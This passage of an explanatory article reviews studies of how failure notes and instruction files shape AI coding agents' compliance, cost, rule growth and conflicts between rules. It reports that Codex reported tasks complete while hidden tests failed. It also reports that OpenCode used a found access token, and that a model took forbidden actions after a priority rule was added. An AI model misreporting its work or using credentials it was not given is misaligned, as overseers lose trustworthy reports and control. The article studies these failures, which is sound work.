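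How well the lessons match the failure seems to matter more than the exact number of lessons. With continued updates to the playbook, Sentry scored 0.47 on WebShop when it retrieved up to three matching lessons, 0.50 with up to five and 0.46 with up to ten. When it picked lessons at random, it scored 0.33.

Showing a note only after a failure works well for advice about recovery but poorly for warnings, because a rule such as "ask before deleting email" has to reach the agent before the deletion. Sentry examines the agent's current action, but it may not catch this one, since a command to delete email is valid and can look like progress. Other failures leave no visible sign. IBM's agent stopped after one page of results with a list that looked complete, so a system watching for loops and confusion would probably have missed the error.

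### IBM's results with larger sets

Jayaram and colleagues found that showing every guideline worked best with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It completed 79.8% of 168 AppWorld tasks without guidelines, 82.7% with 12, 83.9% with 19, 85.7% with 47 and 89.3% with all 191.

The team made the set of 12 by asking a model to summarize the full set in a small number of highly relevant rules. These read well but gained only 2.9 points, compared with 9.5 for the full set. The team concluded that most of the value comes from lessons about particular situations, which a summary leaves out because each came up only once.

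The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. The 47 guidelines that merged at least two lessons raised the score by 5.9 points. Adding the other 144, which came from one lesson each, raised it by another 3.6 points, or six tasks. That is only just above the team's threshold for noise, so the one-off guidelines probably help, but the recurring ones account for more than half of the total gain. The summary may have done badly because it left out many of the recurring guidelines too.

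Other models responded differently. The table gives the share of tasks completed, with the number of guidelines in brackets.

| Model | No guidelines | Small set | All guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | – | 95.2% (207) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% | 94.6% (12) | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, in IBM's CUGA agent | 87.8% | 88.4% (29) | 93.2% (164) |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | – | 87.5% (72) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 82.7% (12) | 89.3% (191) |
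| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 55.4% (about 29) | 51.2% (199) |

GLM-5.3-Flash showed the same pattern as DeepSeek in a different agent, and both runs with all the guidelines beat both runs with none. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 4.1 points from 12 rules, which makes it a partial exception to the advice against summaries. The team did not test the full set on it, so we don't know whether more rules would have helped.

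The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, did best with about 29 guidelines selected for each task. The software always included the high-support guidelines and added others whose original tasks resembled the current one. The model completed seven more tasks with the selected guidelines than with the full set.

It is less clear that the benefit came from choosing guidelines to suit the task. A fixed core of 24 guidelines scored 53.6%, only three tasks behind the selected set. Across IBM's runs, the retrieved guidelines also matched the tasks that improved no better than the tasks that got worse (average similarity scores of 0.463 and 0.468). The weaker model may have benefited mainly from being given less text.

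DeepSeek used 78% more tokens per task with all 191 guidelines because the software sent them again at every step. With 47 guidelines, it used 27% more. gpt-oss-120b used fewer tokens and was more accurate with selected guidelines than with the full set.

Selection also depends on records that software can easily lose. An early version of IBM's system dropped the count of supporting lessons when it merged guidelines, so it could no longer identify which ones had recurred. The team now tests that every merge keeps the counts.

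### Why the two studies differ

The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, agents with all their notes generally did at least as well as agents with none. ACE's full playbook raised the WebShop agent's score from 0.186 to 0.335 even though some of its lessons were harmful. Both studies found that a weaker model did better when shown fewer notes. They conflict over how many to show stronger models, because DeepSeek and GLM-5.3-Flash did best when shown all the notes.

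Qwen3.5-9B is small and may be bad at recognizing which notes apply. This is an obvious explanation, but Ji and colleagues doubt that it is the main one, and expect the problem to grow as agents run longer and collect more notes. They repeated their comparison of Sentry with other monitoring systems on the larger GPT-OSS-120B, and Sentry again did best, but they did not repeat the test of always-visible lessons. GPT-OSS-120B was also the weakest model in IBM's study. Neither study tested how a strong model performs with a permanent list of recovery lessons.

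IBM's comparison between models supports this explanation, but each model wrote its own guidelines, so gpt-oss-120b may have had worse notes as well as more trouble using them. Giving it DeepSeek's guidelines would help separate the two, but IBM does not report such a test.

The kind of lesson may matter just as much. Every lesson in Sentry's playbook describes how to recover from a failure. Of the 290 lessons behind DeepSeek's guidelines, 228 came from successful runs and 62 from failed ones. A lesson about the right way to do a routine job applies whenever the job comes up, so it is less likely to mislead an agent that is doing well. However, the outcome of a run is only a rough guide to the lesson's content, because a successful run can include a recovery and a failed run can teach a general procedure. IBM did not test the lessons from failures separately, so its results are weak evidence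 for keeping a long list of failure notes in view.

The tasks also differed. An AppWorld agent writes code that repeatedly uses the same simulated apps, so a lesson about one app can help on many tasks. A WebShop agent has to know when to stop searching, and advice to keep searching can prevent it from completing the purchase. The Sentry paper used AppWorld for other tests, but measured the effect of always-visible lessons only on WebShop and Mind2Web Replay.

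Finally, Sentry's agent could get a lesson when it needed one, so a permanent copy could add little. IBM's agent couldn't do this, so it worked through the whole task without any guideline it wasn't given at the start.

One experiment could test most of these explanations. It would give a strong and a weak model the same lessons on the same tasks, separate recovery advice from routine procedures, and show each kind either always or only after a failure. Until then, it seems reasonable to keep recovery advice out of the permanent context, particularly for a weak model, and to test the full set of lessons on a strong model before cutting any.

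### What instruction files do to coding agents

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md are the most common form of guidance that an agent always sees. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help coding agents finish real tasks. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects had no such files, and 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written one. The models, none of them current, were Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code.

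Each agent attempted the tasks both without an instruction file and with one that a model had generated using the vendor's recommended command. For the 138 tasks, the agents also attempted those with the developers' own file.

| | Change in success, SWE-bench Lite | Change in success, 138 new tasks | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated file | −0.5 points | −2 points | +20% and +23% |
| Developer-written file | – | +2.4 points | +19% |

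None of these changes in success was statistically significant, but the increases in cost were. Success was about 4 points higher with developer-written files than with generated ones, and this difference was also significant (p = 0.038). In an earlier abstract, Gloaguen and colleagues wrote that the files generally reduced success. In the latest version, they write only that the files do not generally improve it, which fits the results better.

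Generated files probably did worse because they mostly repeated documentation that the agent could already read. When the researchers deleted the projects' other documentation, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. They left Claude Code out of this test to save money. A note is more likely to be worth including if it contains information the agent could not find elsewhere.

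Agents followed the files, so ignored instructions don't explain the extra cost. They used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. With a file, they also ran more tests and searched and read more of the code. When the researchers removed the testing instructions from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost on the 138 tasks fell by 21% with no significant change in success. File length had no clear relationship with cost or success, so the instructions in a file probably mattered more than its length.

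These results provide little evidence about whether failure notes prevent harm, because an agent passed a task if its code passed the tests. A rule against logging personal data could work perfectly without changing the pass rate. It would still raise the cost of every session, including the many in which the agent never works with logs.

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that such files made an agent faster. Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, recreated 124 small code changes from 10 projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and the median output from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. The total number of tokens, most of which the agent reads rather than writes, hardly changed.

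Differences in the tasks may explain why the two studies disagree about efficiency. Lulla's team used only changes of up to 100 lines in up to five files, and chose projects whose AGENTS.md described both the code's structure and its conventions. On a small job, knowing where to look may save more time than extra testing adds, though neither study checked this. Lulla's team looked at 50 results to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt, but did not evaluate whether the code was correct, so their study doesn't show whether the faster agent's work was as good as before.

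### How compliance changes with the number of instructions

Adding a note can make an agent worse at following the notes it already has. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) measured how this effect builds up by asking models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. The rules specified details such as the number of paragraphs and which words to include or avoid, and a program checked every rule. The table shows the share of essays that followed all the rules.

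| Number of rules | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |

These figures look like a collapse, but much of the fall is arithmetic. If a model follows each rule with probability *q*, and failures are independent, then:

chance of following all *N* rules = *q*ᴺ

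For Sonnet 5, the results imply a *q* of about 99.4% with 10 rules, 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40. If *q* had stayed at 99.4%, about 77% of the essays with 40 rules would have followed them all, instead of 24%. So the model became less reliable on each rule, though not dramatically. These estimates are rough because the rules varied in difficulty and the mix changed as the list grew.

Even a small drop in how often an agent follows a note can matter a lot if the note is about a severe harm. By the same calculation, the chance of breaking a given rule rises from about 0.6% with 10 rules to 3.5% with 40. If a similar change happened in a deployed agent, adding 30 minor notes would make it more than five times as likely to break the one about a severe harm.

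Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found steeper declines with harder rules, such as never using a particular letter. Across 15 models, the average chance of following each rule fitted this formula, where *k* is the number of rules:

chance of following each rule = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Each added rule cut the chance that a model followed all of them by about 8% of its previous value, giving roughly 41% with eight rules. The cut was only 2.3% per rule for Claude Opus 4.7 but about 28% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 did best overall, but with seven rules it still followed all of them less than half the time. Vasileva also found that failures on different rules were nearly independent, so separating rules that might interfere with each other would gain little.

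Both experiments were harder than ordinary agent work because every rule applied to every answer. A typical task might involve only a few of DeepSeek's 191 guidelines. This is probably why a long list can still help an agent, even though no model in Eliav's test could reliably follow 80 rules at once.

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in conditions closer to real use, on 60 coding tasks. Each task came with 25 to 35 rules spread across places such as the system prompt, tool descriptions and project files. The models followed 72.1% to 85.9% of the rules that applied, but 66.1% to 78.6% of those that went against what models tend to do. Many failure notes are rules of this harder kind, because someone wrote them after the agent's usual behaviour caused a problem.

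The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model made most of the judgements, and a different judge agreed with only 62% of a small sample. Huang and colleagues also did not vary the number of rules, so their results don't show how much a shorter list would have helped.

Evidence on how the length of real instruction files affects compliance is less consistent. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (Liu, Yang and Zhao, 2026) cites two recent studies that found no drop in compliance as files grew, although only within a small range of sizes. In the paper's own experiments, adding irrelevant rules from real files reduced compliance. The effect is probably real but hard to detect when a file is short.

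Liu and colleagues also work out when adding every useful note is a mistake. In their model, each note contributes:

chance it is relevant × gain from following it × chance the agent follows it − cost of including it

The value of a file is the sum of the values of its notes. If the chance of following one note doesn't depend on the others, the best policy is to add every note whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. But if each new note makes the agent less likely to follow the rest, a file of individually useful notes can be much worse than a file with only some of them. One paper proves that if an agent can follow only a limited number of notes per session on average, the best file has a maximum size, however many good candidates there are. In the paper's experiments with two models, the best size stayed about the same as the pool of candidates grew from 200 to 3,200.

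Besides shortening the list, an agent's software could repeat the most important notes. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment by Mittal in which models followed fewer instructions as requirements were added. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%. Similarly, the software could show the rule about deleting email again just before the agent runs a command that deletes any, when the rule is certain to be relevant and the agent can still follow it.

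## Why lists of rules keep growing

If an agent can follow only a limited number of notes, people have to delete old ones as they add new ones. Understandably, they mostly don't. People add a rule just after a failure, when everyone can see what it is for, and writing it takes only a minute. Deleting a rule shortens the file too little for anyone to notice, and it risks bringing back an obvious failure.

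It is also hard to tell whether a rule is still needed. When a failure stops happening, the rule may be preventing it, or the danger may have gone, perhaps because the team switched to a better model. The agent behaves the same way in both cases. The team can test the rule by removing it, but a rare failure takes many runs to show up. If the agent would repeat the failure on 1 task in 100 without the rule, it would still have about a 60% chance of completing 50 tasks without that failure (0.99⁵⁰).

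### Rules that overlap

Suppose an agent's instruction file contains Rule A, "ask before deleting email," and Rule B, "show the plan and wait for approval before changing the mailbox."

| Rules in the file | Does the agent delete email without approval? |
|---|---|
| A and B | No |
| A only | No |
| B only | No |
| Neither | Yes |

If a developer removes rule A, sees no harm and puts it back, they will conclude that A is unnecessary. The same test on rule B gives the same result. But if the developer then deletes both, the failure returns.

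Leaving A out while testing B avoids this mistake, but the result can depend on the order of the tests. Suppose there is a third rule, "ask before archiving email," and the mailbox holds no other dangers. A developer who tests B first will find that the other two rules cover everything B does, so they will delete B and keep two rules when B alone would have been enough.

A developer might have to try every combination of rules to be sure of finding the shortest list that works. A list of *n* rules has 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten rules and more than a million for twenty. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026), Chakrabarti argues that instruction files grow because this search takes so much testing. Once everyone has forgotten why a rule was written, only testing can show whether it is safe to delete.

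Developers don't need the shortest possible list of rules, so they can try removing rules one at a time, which takes only about as many tests as there are rules. But each test needs enough runs to catch a rare failure, so deleting a rule safely takes far more work than adding one.

### What happened in 1,867 repositories

Chakrabarti also measured the growth in 1,867 repositories (projects stored with their full history) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each had a CLAUDE.md, an AGENTS.md or the equivalent file for GitHub's Copilot. Chakrabarti used software to track 247,694 instructions from the commit (a saved set of changes) that added each one to the commit that removed it, if any.

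On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled, peaking at 226% above its first version. The instructions themselves were only about 5% longer by the end.

Files that grew enormously raise the average considerably. The median file grew much less, by only about 19%. About 64% of the repositories with more than one version gained instructions, and 27% lost them.

Chakrabarti estimates that only about 1.5% of the instructions stated the failure they were meant to fix. Many others may also have come from failures, but the data cover instruction files in general, not failure notes specifically.

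| What happened to the instruction | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the file when the record ended | 122,424 | 49% |
| Removed in a wholesale rewrite | 84,233 | 34% |
| Deleted outside a rewrite | 40,355 | 16% |
| Moved to another file | 682 | 0.3% |

Wholesale rewrites, defined here as commits that removed at least 75% of a file's instructions, accounted for 67.2% of all removals. The typical rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12. So people removed old instructions mostly by clearing out the file rather than by reviewing rules one at a time.

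After the rewrite, growth resumed at 4.8% per commit, compared with 2.8% before. Part of that difference may be arithmetic, since one new rule is a larger percentage of a shorter file. When Chakrabarti counted any commit that removed a quarter of the instructions as a rewrite, growth was no longer faster afterwards. Even so, in the 52 cases with a long enough record, the median file was still 61% below its old size ten commits later.

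Chakrabarti suspects that rewrites remove rules that are still needed, which people then add back after new failures. The evidence is that 60% of the additions that restated an old instruction restored one that a rewrite had removed. But rewrites made about 67% of all removals, so the share would be roughly the same if people restored instructions removed by rewrites no more often than other removed instructions.

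### Deletion hazard

An instruction's deletion hazard is the chance that the next commit to the file deletes it, given that it has lasted until then. Chakrabarti left wholesale rewrites out of this measure. The hazard fell as instructions got older:

*h*(*a*) = *s* × e^(−*ba*)

Here *a* is the instruction's age, counted in commits to the file, *s* sets the starting level and *b* sets how fast the hazard falls. Chakrabarti estimated *s* at 0.072 and *b* at 0.222. The hazard is therefore 5.8% at the first commit after the instruction is added, 2.4% at the fifth and 0.8% at the tenth, halving about every three commits.

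The hazard falls so quickly that most instructions outlast it. Multiplying the chances of surviving each commit gives:

chance that nobody ever deletes it individually = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × (1 − *h*(3)) × … = 74.5%

The size of a file depends on how many instructions people add and how long each one lasts. If a team starts with an empty file and adds *n* instructions at every commit, then:

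expected size after *T* commits = *n* × (*S*(0) + *S*(1) + … + *S*(*T* − 1))

*S*(*a*) is the chance that an instruction is still in the file after *a* commits. The file contains whatever is left from each past commit. If *S*(*a*) falls towards zero quickly enough, the file settles at a fixed size. If *S*(*a*) levels off at 74.5%, each new commit permanently adds about three-quarters of its instructions.

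The table assumes one new instruction per commit and no rewrites. For comparison, the last column uses a hazard of 3% at every age, about what Chakrabarti got by fitting a constant hazard to the data.

| Commits | Size if the hazard falls with age | Size if the hazard stays at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38 | 26 |
| 100 | 76 | 32 |
| 200 | 150 | 33 |

If a rule's chance of being deleted stays constant as the rule ages, deletions eventually catch up with additions, even when that chance is small, but if the chance falls with age, they never do. The 74.5% of instructions said to last forever is an estimate from the fitted curve, not a count, and the curve differs a lot between projects.

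Chakrabarti attributes the falling hazard to forgetting. People were 1.33 times as likely to delete an instruction they had written themselves as one written by somebody else. This is consistent with forgetting, since people are more likely to remember why they wrote an instruction than why somebody else did. But they may instead feel freer to delete their own work.

A more serious rival explanation is that teams remove bad instructions early, so the old ones that remain are mostly good. A model based on this explanation fitted the data worse than the forgetting model. Under one of two estimation methods the gap was modest, with the rival model scoring 0.54 and the forgetting model 0.66, where 1 is a perfect fit. The data are observational and can't show how much of the growth consists of rules that teams would be right to keep.

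### Testing whether recorded reasons help

If people keep rules because they have forgotten the reasons for them, writing the reasons down should keep lists shorter. Chakrabarti tested this in an experiment, using models in place of people. The tasks came from IFEval, a benchmark of writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as using no commas. Each task had two or three requirements, which Chakrabarti hid. The test then repeated this cycle for 51 rounds:

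1. One model, the executor, writes a response by following the current list of instructions.
2. A program checks the response against a sample of the hidden requirements. If it fails, the program returns only a vague complaint, such as that the word count is off.
3. Another model, the maintainer, adds or deletes instructions. It has no memory of earlier rounds.

In one version, the maintainer attached a comment to each change. Later maintainers could read it, but the executor could not. Each comment recorded the failure that prompted the instruction, a guess about the hidden requirement, the evidence for the guess, what would prove it wrong, and any guesses already ruled out.

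Excess size is the percentage by which a list is longer than the benchmark's own list, which averaged 2.2 instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both roles on 184 tasks.

| | Instructions at the end | Excess size | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comments | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic comments from a fixed pool | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Comments recording the reasons | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

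The comments were the only planned difference, so this is good evidence that they kept the lists short. But the shorter lists worked no better. The benchmark's own instructions met 85.6% of the requirements, so an excess of 1.4% means that a list had about the right number of instructions, though they may not have been the right ones. Even the longer lists had only six or seven instructions, too few to show how pruning would affect an agent with a hundred.

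A 15-round version shows why length alone is a poor measure. In that version, comments cut the excess from 56.0% to 12.7%, measured against a slightly shorter reference list. Chakrabarti also gave some maintainers comments from other tasks about unrelated requirements. Their lists ended up just as short but met 5.1 percentage points fewer requirements. The irrelevant reasons probably led maintainers to delete instructions that worked. A comment with a wrong diagnosis could likewise lead them to delete a good failure note.

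The content of the comments also mattered. In a test on 64 tasks, maintainers who wrote free-form comments ended with lists 83.6% longer than the reference, almost the same as the 84.1% without comments. With structured comments, the lists were 6.0% shorter than the reference. Asking people to "explain the rule" may therefore achieve little unless they record what failed and what would show that the rule is wrong.

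Showing the comments to the executor as well made the lists longer and didn't help it meet more requirements. These requirements concerned things like word counts and capital letters, which leave little room for judgement about when a rule applies, so agents may still need to know the purpose of a rule in other tasks.

Better models wrote longer lists, so a team can't assume that a stronger model will keep its own notes short. When Chakrabarti changed only the model maintaining the list, the lists maintained without comments exceeded the reference length by 68% for Haiku 4.5, 207% for Sonnet 5 and 572% for Opus 5. Comments cut Opus 5's excess by 351 percentage points and raised the share of requirements met by about 8 points, but its lists were still more than three times as long as the reference.

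The hidden requirements stayed the same throughout, and the program checked them often. But many rounds could pass without anything reminding the maintainer why a rule about a rare accident is there.

### Pruning real instruction files

Chakrabarti also ran a small test on 11 real files whose owners had later rewritten them. A model read each project's history up to the rewrite and wrote a comment explaining every instruction. Another model then pruned the original file, with or without those comments. Haiku 4.5 attempted 37 real tasks with each version of the files, and two other models judged how well it followed the instructions the owners had kept.

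| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| Owners' rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Chakrabarti reports a 17.7% improvement in instruction-following from the owners' rewrite to the last version, but the gain over the original file is only 2.1 percentage points. The test used only 11 files and one pruning run for each version, so the safest conclusion is that comments let the model delete about 19 of 111 instructions without an obvious loss. Without comments, the model deleted only about 7, and the agent then followed fewer instructions than before.

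Chakrabarti warns that automated pruning will remove some rules whose reasons are still sound, and recommends keeping a person involved and excluding safety-relevant instructions. That is sensible because the experiments provide little evidence about rare failures. But if teams never review the excluded safety notes by hand, those notes will pile up.

### How written rules change in organizations

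Organizations accumulated rules long before AI agents did. In *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), James March, Martin Schulz and Xueguang Zhou studied Stanford University's written rules from 1891 to 1987. According to Vakkuri's Finnish review, *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto* (2002), they found that Stanford created more rules than it abolished, but that the growth was neither exponential nor directly tied to the university's size. March and colleagues saw the rules as a record of learning and did not think that useless ones inevitably accumulate.

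Growth can also slow by itself. Schulz (1998) found that a large American research university produced new rules more slowly as its stock of rules grew. Schulz argues that existing rules cover more of the problems that come up, so fewer problems seem to need a new rule.

Instruction files show no such slowdown. In Chakrabarti's data, a file with twice as many instructions received about 10% more additions, possibly because a university rule usually needs approval, while anyone working on a project can add a line to AGENTS.md. The comparison is rough, because Schulz followed one institution over time and Chakrabarti pooled many projects.

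Organizations also revise their rules, which lets them respond to a new problem without adding another rule. Osadchiy, in *The Dynamics of Formal Organization*, cites Beck and Kieser's study of a German bank that changed its 246 personnel rules about 655 times in eighteen years, an average of one change to each rule about every seven years.

Some bodies of rules shrink. *Weber and legal rule evolution*, by Jennings, Schulz and colleagues, traces a water law over 90 years. The law expanded gradually, collapsed quickly and ended up smaller, rather like an instruction file after a complete rewrite.

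### More training than there were days

The US Army has required more training than its units had time to complete. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) cites a 2002 study which found that company commanders had 297 days of required training and only 256 days in which to do it. A decade later, Army inspectors visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all their mandatory training and administrative tasks while preparing to deploy.

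Many requirements together caused this. Wong and Gerras write that everyone who adds a requirement sincerely believes in it. To remove one, a senior leader has to tell its sponsor that the issue is not a priority, and may take the blame if something goes wrong. They compare the Army to "a compulsive hoarder" that readily accepts new demands and hates to discard old ones.

Officers seldom felt able to report that they had not done the training, so they reported that they had. One captain described squads of nine that picked their smartest member to take an online course nine times so everyone had a certificate. Another said his unit had met its quarterly requirement for sexual assault prevention training by gathering soldiers around a radio and telling them, "Don't touch girls." Staff officers at the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras they knew the compliance data were wrong.

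The false reports hid the overload. Because of them, the Army also couldn't reliably tell which requirements soldiers were meeting, so it lacked information it needed to decide what to cut. Officers chose for themselves which requirements were trivial, and they disagreed. Some thought it acceptable not to report an accidental weapon discharge, while others considered it a serious breach of discipline.

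An agent with more rules than it can follow will break some of them, and they may not be the ones its developer would have chosen. The developer can at least check the record of the agent's actions instead of relying on the agent's own account.

Wong and Gerras spoke with scores of officers but did not survey a representative sample, so their work can't show how common false reporting was. The comparison of 297 days with 256 doesn't depend on those conversations. A later RAND study also found company leaders overworked and frustrated by mandatory training, according to Audacy's *Study says soldiers are overworked*.

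Their main remedy was for a central authority to review all the requirements together and consider the total time they take. Someone reviewing them one at a time would miss the problem, because each requirement may look reasonable by itself, just as each line in an instruction file may.

### Safety clutter

In 2018 the safety researcher Andrew Rae and colleagues gave the name "safety clutter" to procedures, paperwork and activities done in the name of safety that don't make the work safer. *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the examples from that research, including duplicated activities and forms that nobody reads. It also lists rules created after incidents without any basis in law, which are very close to failure notes.

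Rae's team found the same imbalance between adding and removing safety activities. According to myosh, a safety-software vendor, none of the organizations the team studied required evidence before adding one.

Lim and colleagues interviewed 18 people from Australian construction companies, clients, regulators, unions and other bodies. One described a company that required drivers to fill in a form to manage their journeys. The company later installed real-time vehicle tracking but kept the form without asking whether it still added anything.

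Another described safety documents that had grown to between 60 and 90 pages. Employers knew that workers didn't read them, so they introduced a short card for assessing hazards on the spot. The card repeated much of the same content, and employers kept the long documents as well. A team that repeats an ignored instruction in capital letters, without asking why the agent ignored it, makes a similar mistake.

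It is less clear how much harm the clutter does. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports on a study of North American construction, where serious injuries and deaths have stopped falling despite decades of investment in safety. The researchers consider clutter a significant reason, because it takes time and attention away from protecting workers. This is plausible, but the plateau could have many other causes.

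Lim and colleagues point out that the effects of removing supposed clutter remain untested. Their interviews show which practices people consider useless, but workers may consider a rule useless because it has worked and they have never seen the kind of accident it prevents.

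## Contradictory, outdated and self-repeating guidance

A new note can conflict with any note already on the list. Twenty notes form 190 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so nobody is likely to compare them all. Even a list with no conflicts can go out of date. A mistaken note can also lead an agent to write new notes that repeat the mistake.

### Two reasonable rules that clashed

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave coding agents a 278-word file of rules, two of which unintentionally conflicted. One required an idempotency key for any operation a caller might retry, such as a payment. This key is a marker sent with a request so that sending it twice does not, for example, charge a customer twice. The other rule required the agent to implement exactly what the task asks.

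These rules conflict only when a task involves an operation that a caller might retry and the task doesn't mention a key. An agent that adds the key then does more than the task requires, and one that leaves it out breaks the first rule. A third rule, to settle ambiguity by choosing "the strictest reading consistent with the task," could support either choice.

Dhuri built 20 small web applications, each with a three-step task and hidden tests of the result. The agents worked with no file, the rules file, or a neutral file of about the same length with no checkable rules. Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code the day before the run. Claude Code attempted all 20 applications and the other agents about 12 each. The table shows the share of hidden tests passed at the end.

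| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, followed the rule about idempotency keys even where the task did not require one. In one application, it built a service that issues access credentials and made it reject any request without a key. The hidden tests never sent a key, so two of the three failed. Codex's own tests passed because it had written them to fit its reading of the rules. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported the task complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Those 11 steps came from only four applications, since an error in the first step carried over to the next two.

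Codex passed every test with the neutral file, so the extra text alone did not cause the drop. Codex's reading of the rules is defensible. The hidden tests reflect Dhuri's reading, but a company that wanted keys everywhere might have preferred Codex's version. The other three agents read the same rules differently from Codex, so a team that switches agents could get different behaviour from an unchanged file. Each combination ran only once, so we don't know how often Codex would make the same choice.

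The study could not show whether the file prevents bugs, because the agents made none of the mistakes its rules address. Automatic checkers flagged 31 possible cases, and all were false alarms.

Dhuri also tested four kinds of forbidden action: using a banned route after a service refuses a request, taking a destructive shortcut, obeying an instruction planted in the project, and installing a planted software package. Each test had 15 runs per condition, below the registered minimum of 20, so Dhuri draws no conclusion from any of them. In three of the four tests, a mistake in the launch script also meant that every run, with or without the rules file, took place behind software that blocked the forbidden requests. Agents in these tests attempted such a request in 3 of 45 runs without the file and 2 of 45 with it.

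The file may have helped in one test. Without it, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project in all five runs of the destructive-shortcut test. With the file, which had an added rule against using credentials the agent had not been given, no found token reached the service in five runs, although the blocking software had to stop one attempt.

### Conflicts in real instruction files

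To see how common conflicts are, dos Santos and colleagues had a model search the instruction files of 100 popular projects. It flagged 28 files, and a researcher confirmed conflicts in 16 of them. One project, inkline, had a rule to put components in packages/ui/components, followed by instructions to create each new one in packages/components.

Thirteen of the 16 files with conflicts had at least 200 lines, compared with 42 of all 100 files. This is to be expected, because longer lists contain many more pairs of rules. The researcher checked only the files the model had flagged, so other files may also have had conflicts. A search like this could also miss a conflict like the one in Dhuri's file, which appears only when a particular task brings the two rules together.

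Dos Santos and colleagues quote Anthropic's warning that Claude "may pick one arbitrarily" when two rules contradict each other. A single run may therefore not reveal the conflict, because the agent could happen to follow the intended rule.

Some conflicts are easy to settle once someone notices them. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026) describes a Microsoft team that turned accepted code-review comments into rules for its agents. The team had 18 behavioural rules within four weeks and found one real conflict. Rule 1 required code to release every object of a certain kind after use. Rule 8 prohibited code from releasing network clients that came from a shared factory, although they are objects of that kind. A code review exposed the conflict, and the team narrowed Rule 1.

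That question was factual, and how the software framework works determines the correct answer. The conflict in Dhuri's file is about priorities, so someone has to decide whether safe retries matter more than sticking to the task.

### When a memory contradicts a skill

Notes stored in different places can also conflict. An agent may have both a memory of its user's preferences and a skill, which is a written procedure that a developer supplies for a type of task. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, wrote 52 scenarios in which the two disagree and ran them on three open models, all fairly small or old. Pandey treated neither source as correct and recorded only which one the model followed.

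The table shows how often each model followed the skill.

| What the conflict is about | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact, such as which server to use | 52% | 81% | 88% |
| The format of the answer | 39% | 32% | 87% |
| The procedure to follow | 48% | 84% | 94% |
| Permission to act | 77% | 97% | 28% |

In the permission conflicts, the user's memory forbade an action that the skill required, such as changing a database without approval. GPT-OSS-20B usually didn't take the action, while Llama 3.3 70B almost always did.

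When Pandey moved the skill closer to the user's request, all three models also followed it more often in conflicts about facts and procedures. A developer who rearranges the context for an unrelated reason could therefore change which note the agent follows.

Pandey tried to resolve such conflicts by adding an instruction that skills always override memories. This mostly worked on the two larger models. But GPT-OSS-20B took the forbidden action in 90% of permission conflicts, up from 28% without the instruction, even though the instruction did not mention safety. A general priority rule, perhaps added to settle formatting questions, can therefore make a model ignore a note written to prevent serious harm.

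The models did not mention the conflict in 89% of the 1,383 runs. That figure may exaggerate the problem for deployed agents, because a model that acted in these runs nearly always output only the tool call, while a deployed agent usually writes a report after finishing the work.

Software can instead settle some conflicts before they reach the model. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes a system that turns users' corrections into rules and replaces a person's earlier rule with their later one. If rules from different people conflict, the system uses the current user's rule. If that user has no rule on the matter, it uses the rule with the most corrections behind it, or none if there is no majority. This is sensible for preferences, such as which revenue measure a report should use, but riskier for safety, because the system could drop a warning based on a single accident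 in favor of a habit that many people share.

### Why agents follow outdated files

A note can also conflict with the code it describes. Suppose a team's instruction file requires Python's print command for reporting progress, and the team later switches all its code to a logging system. If nobody updates the file, the agent has a written rule that contradicts the examples throughout the project.

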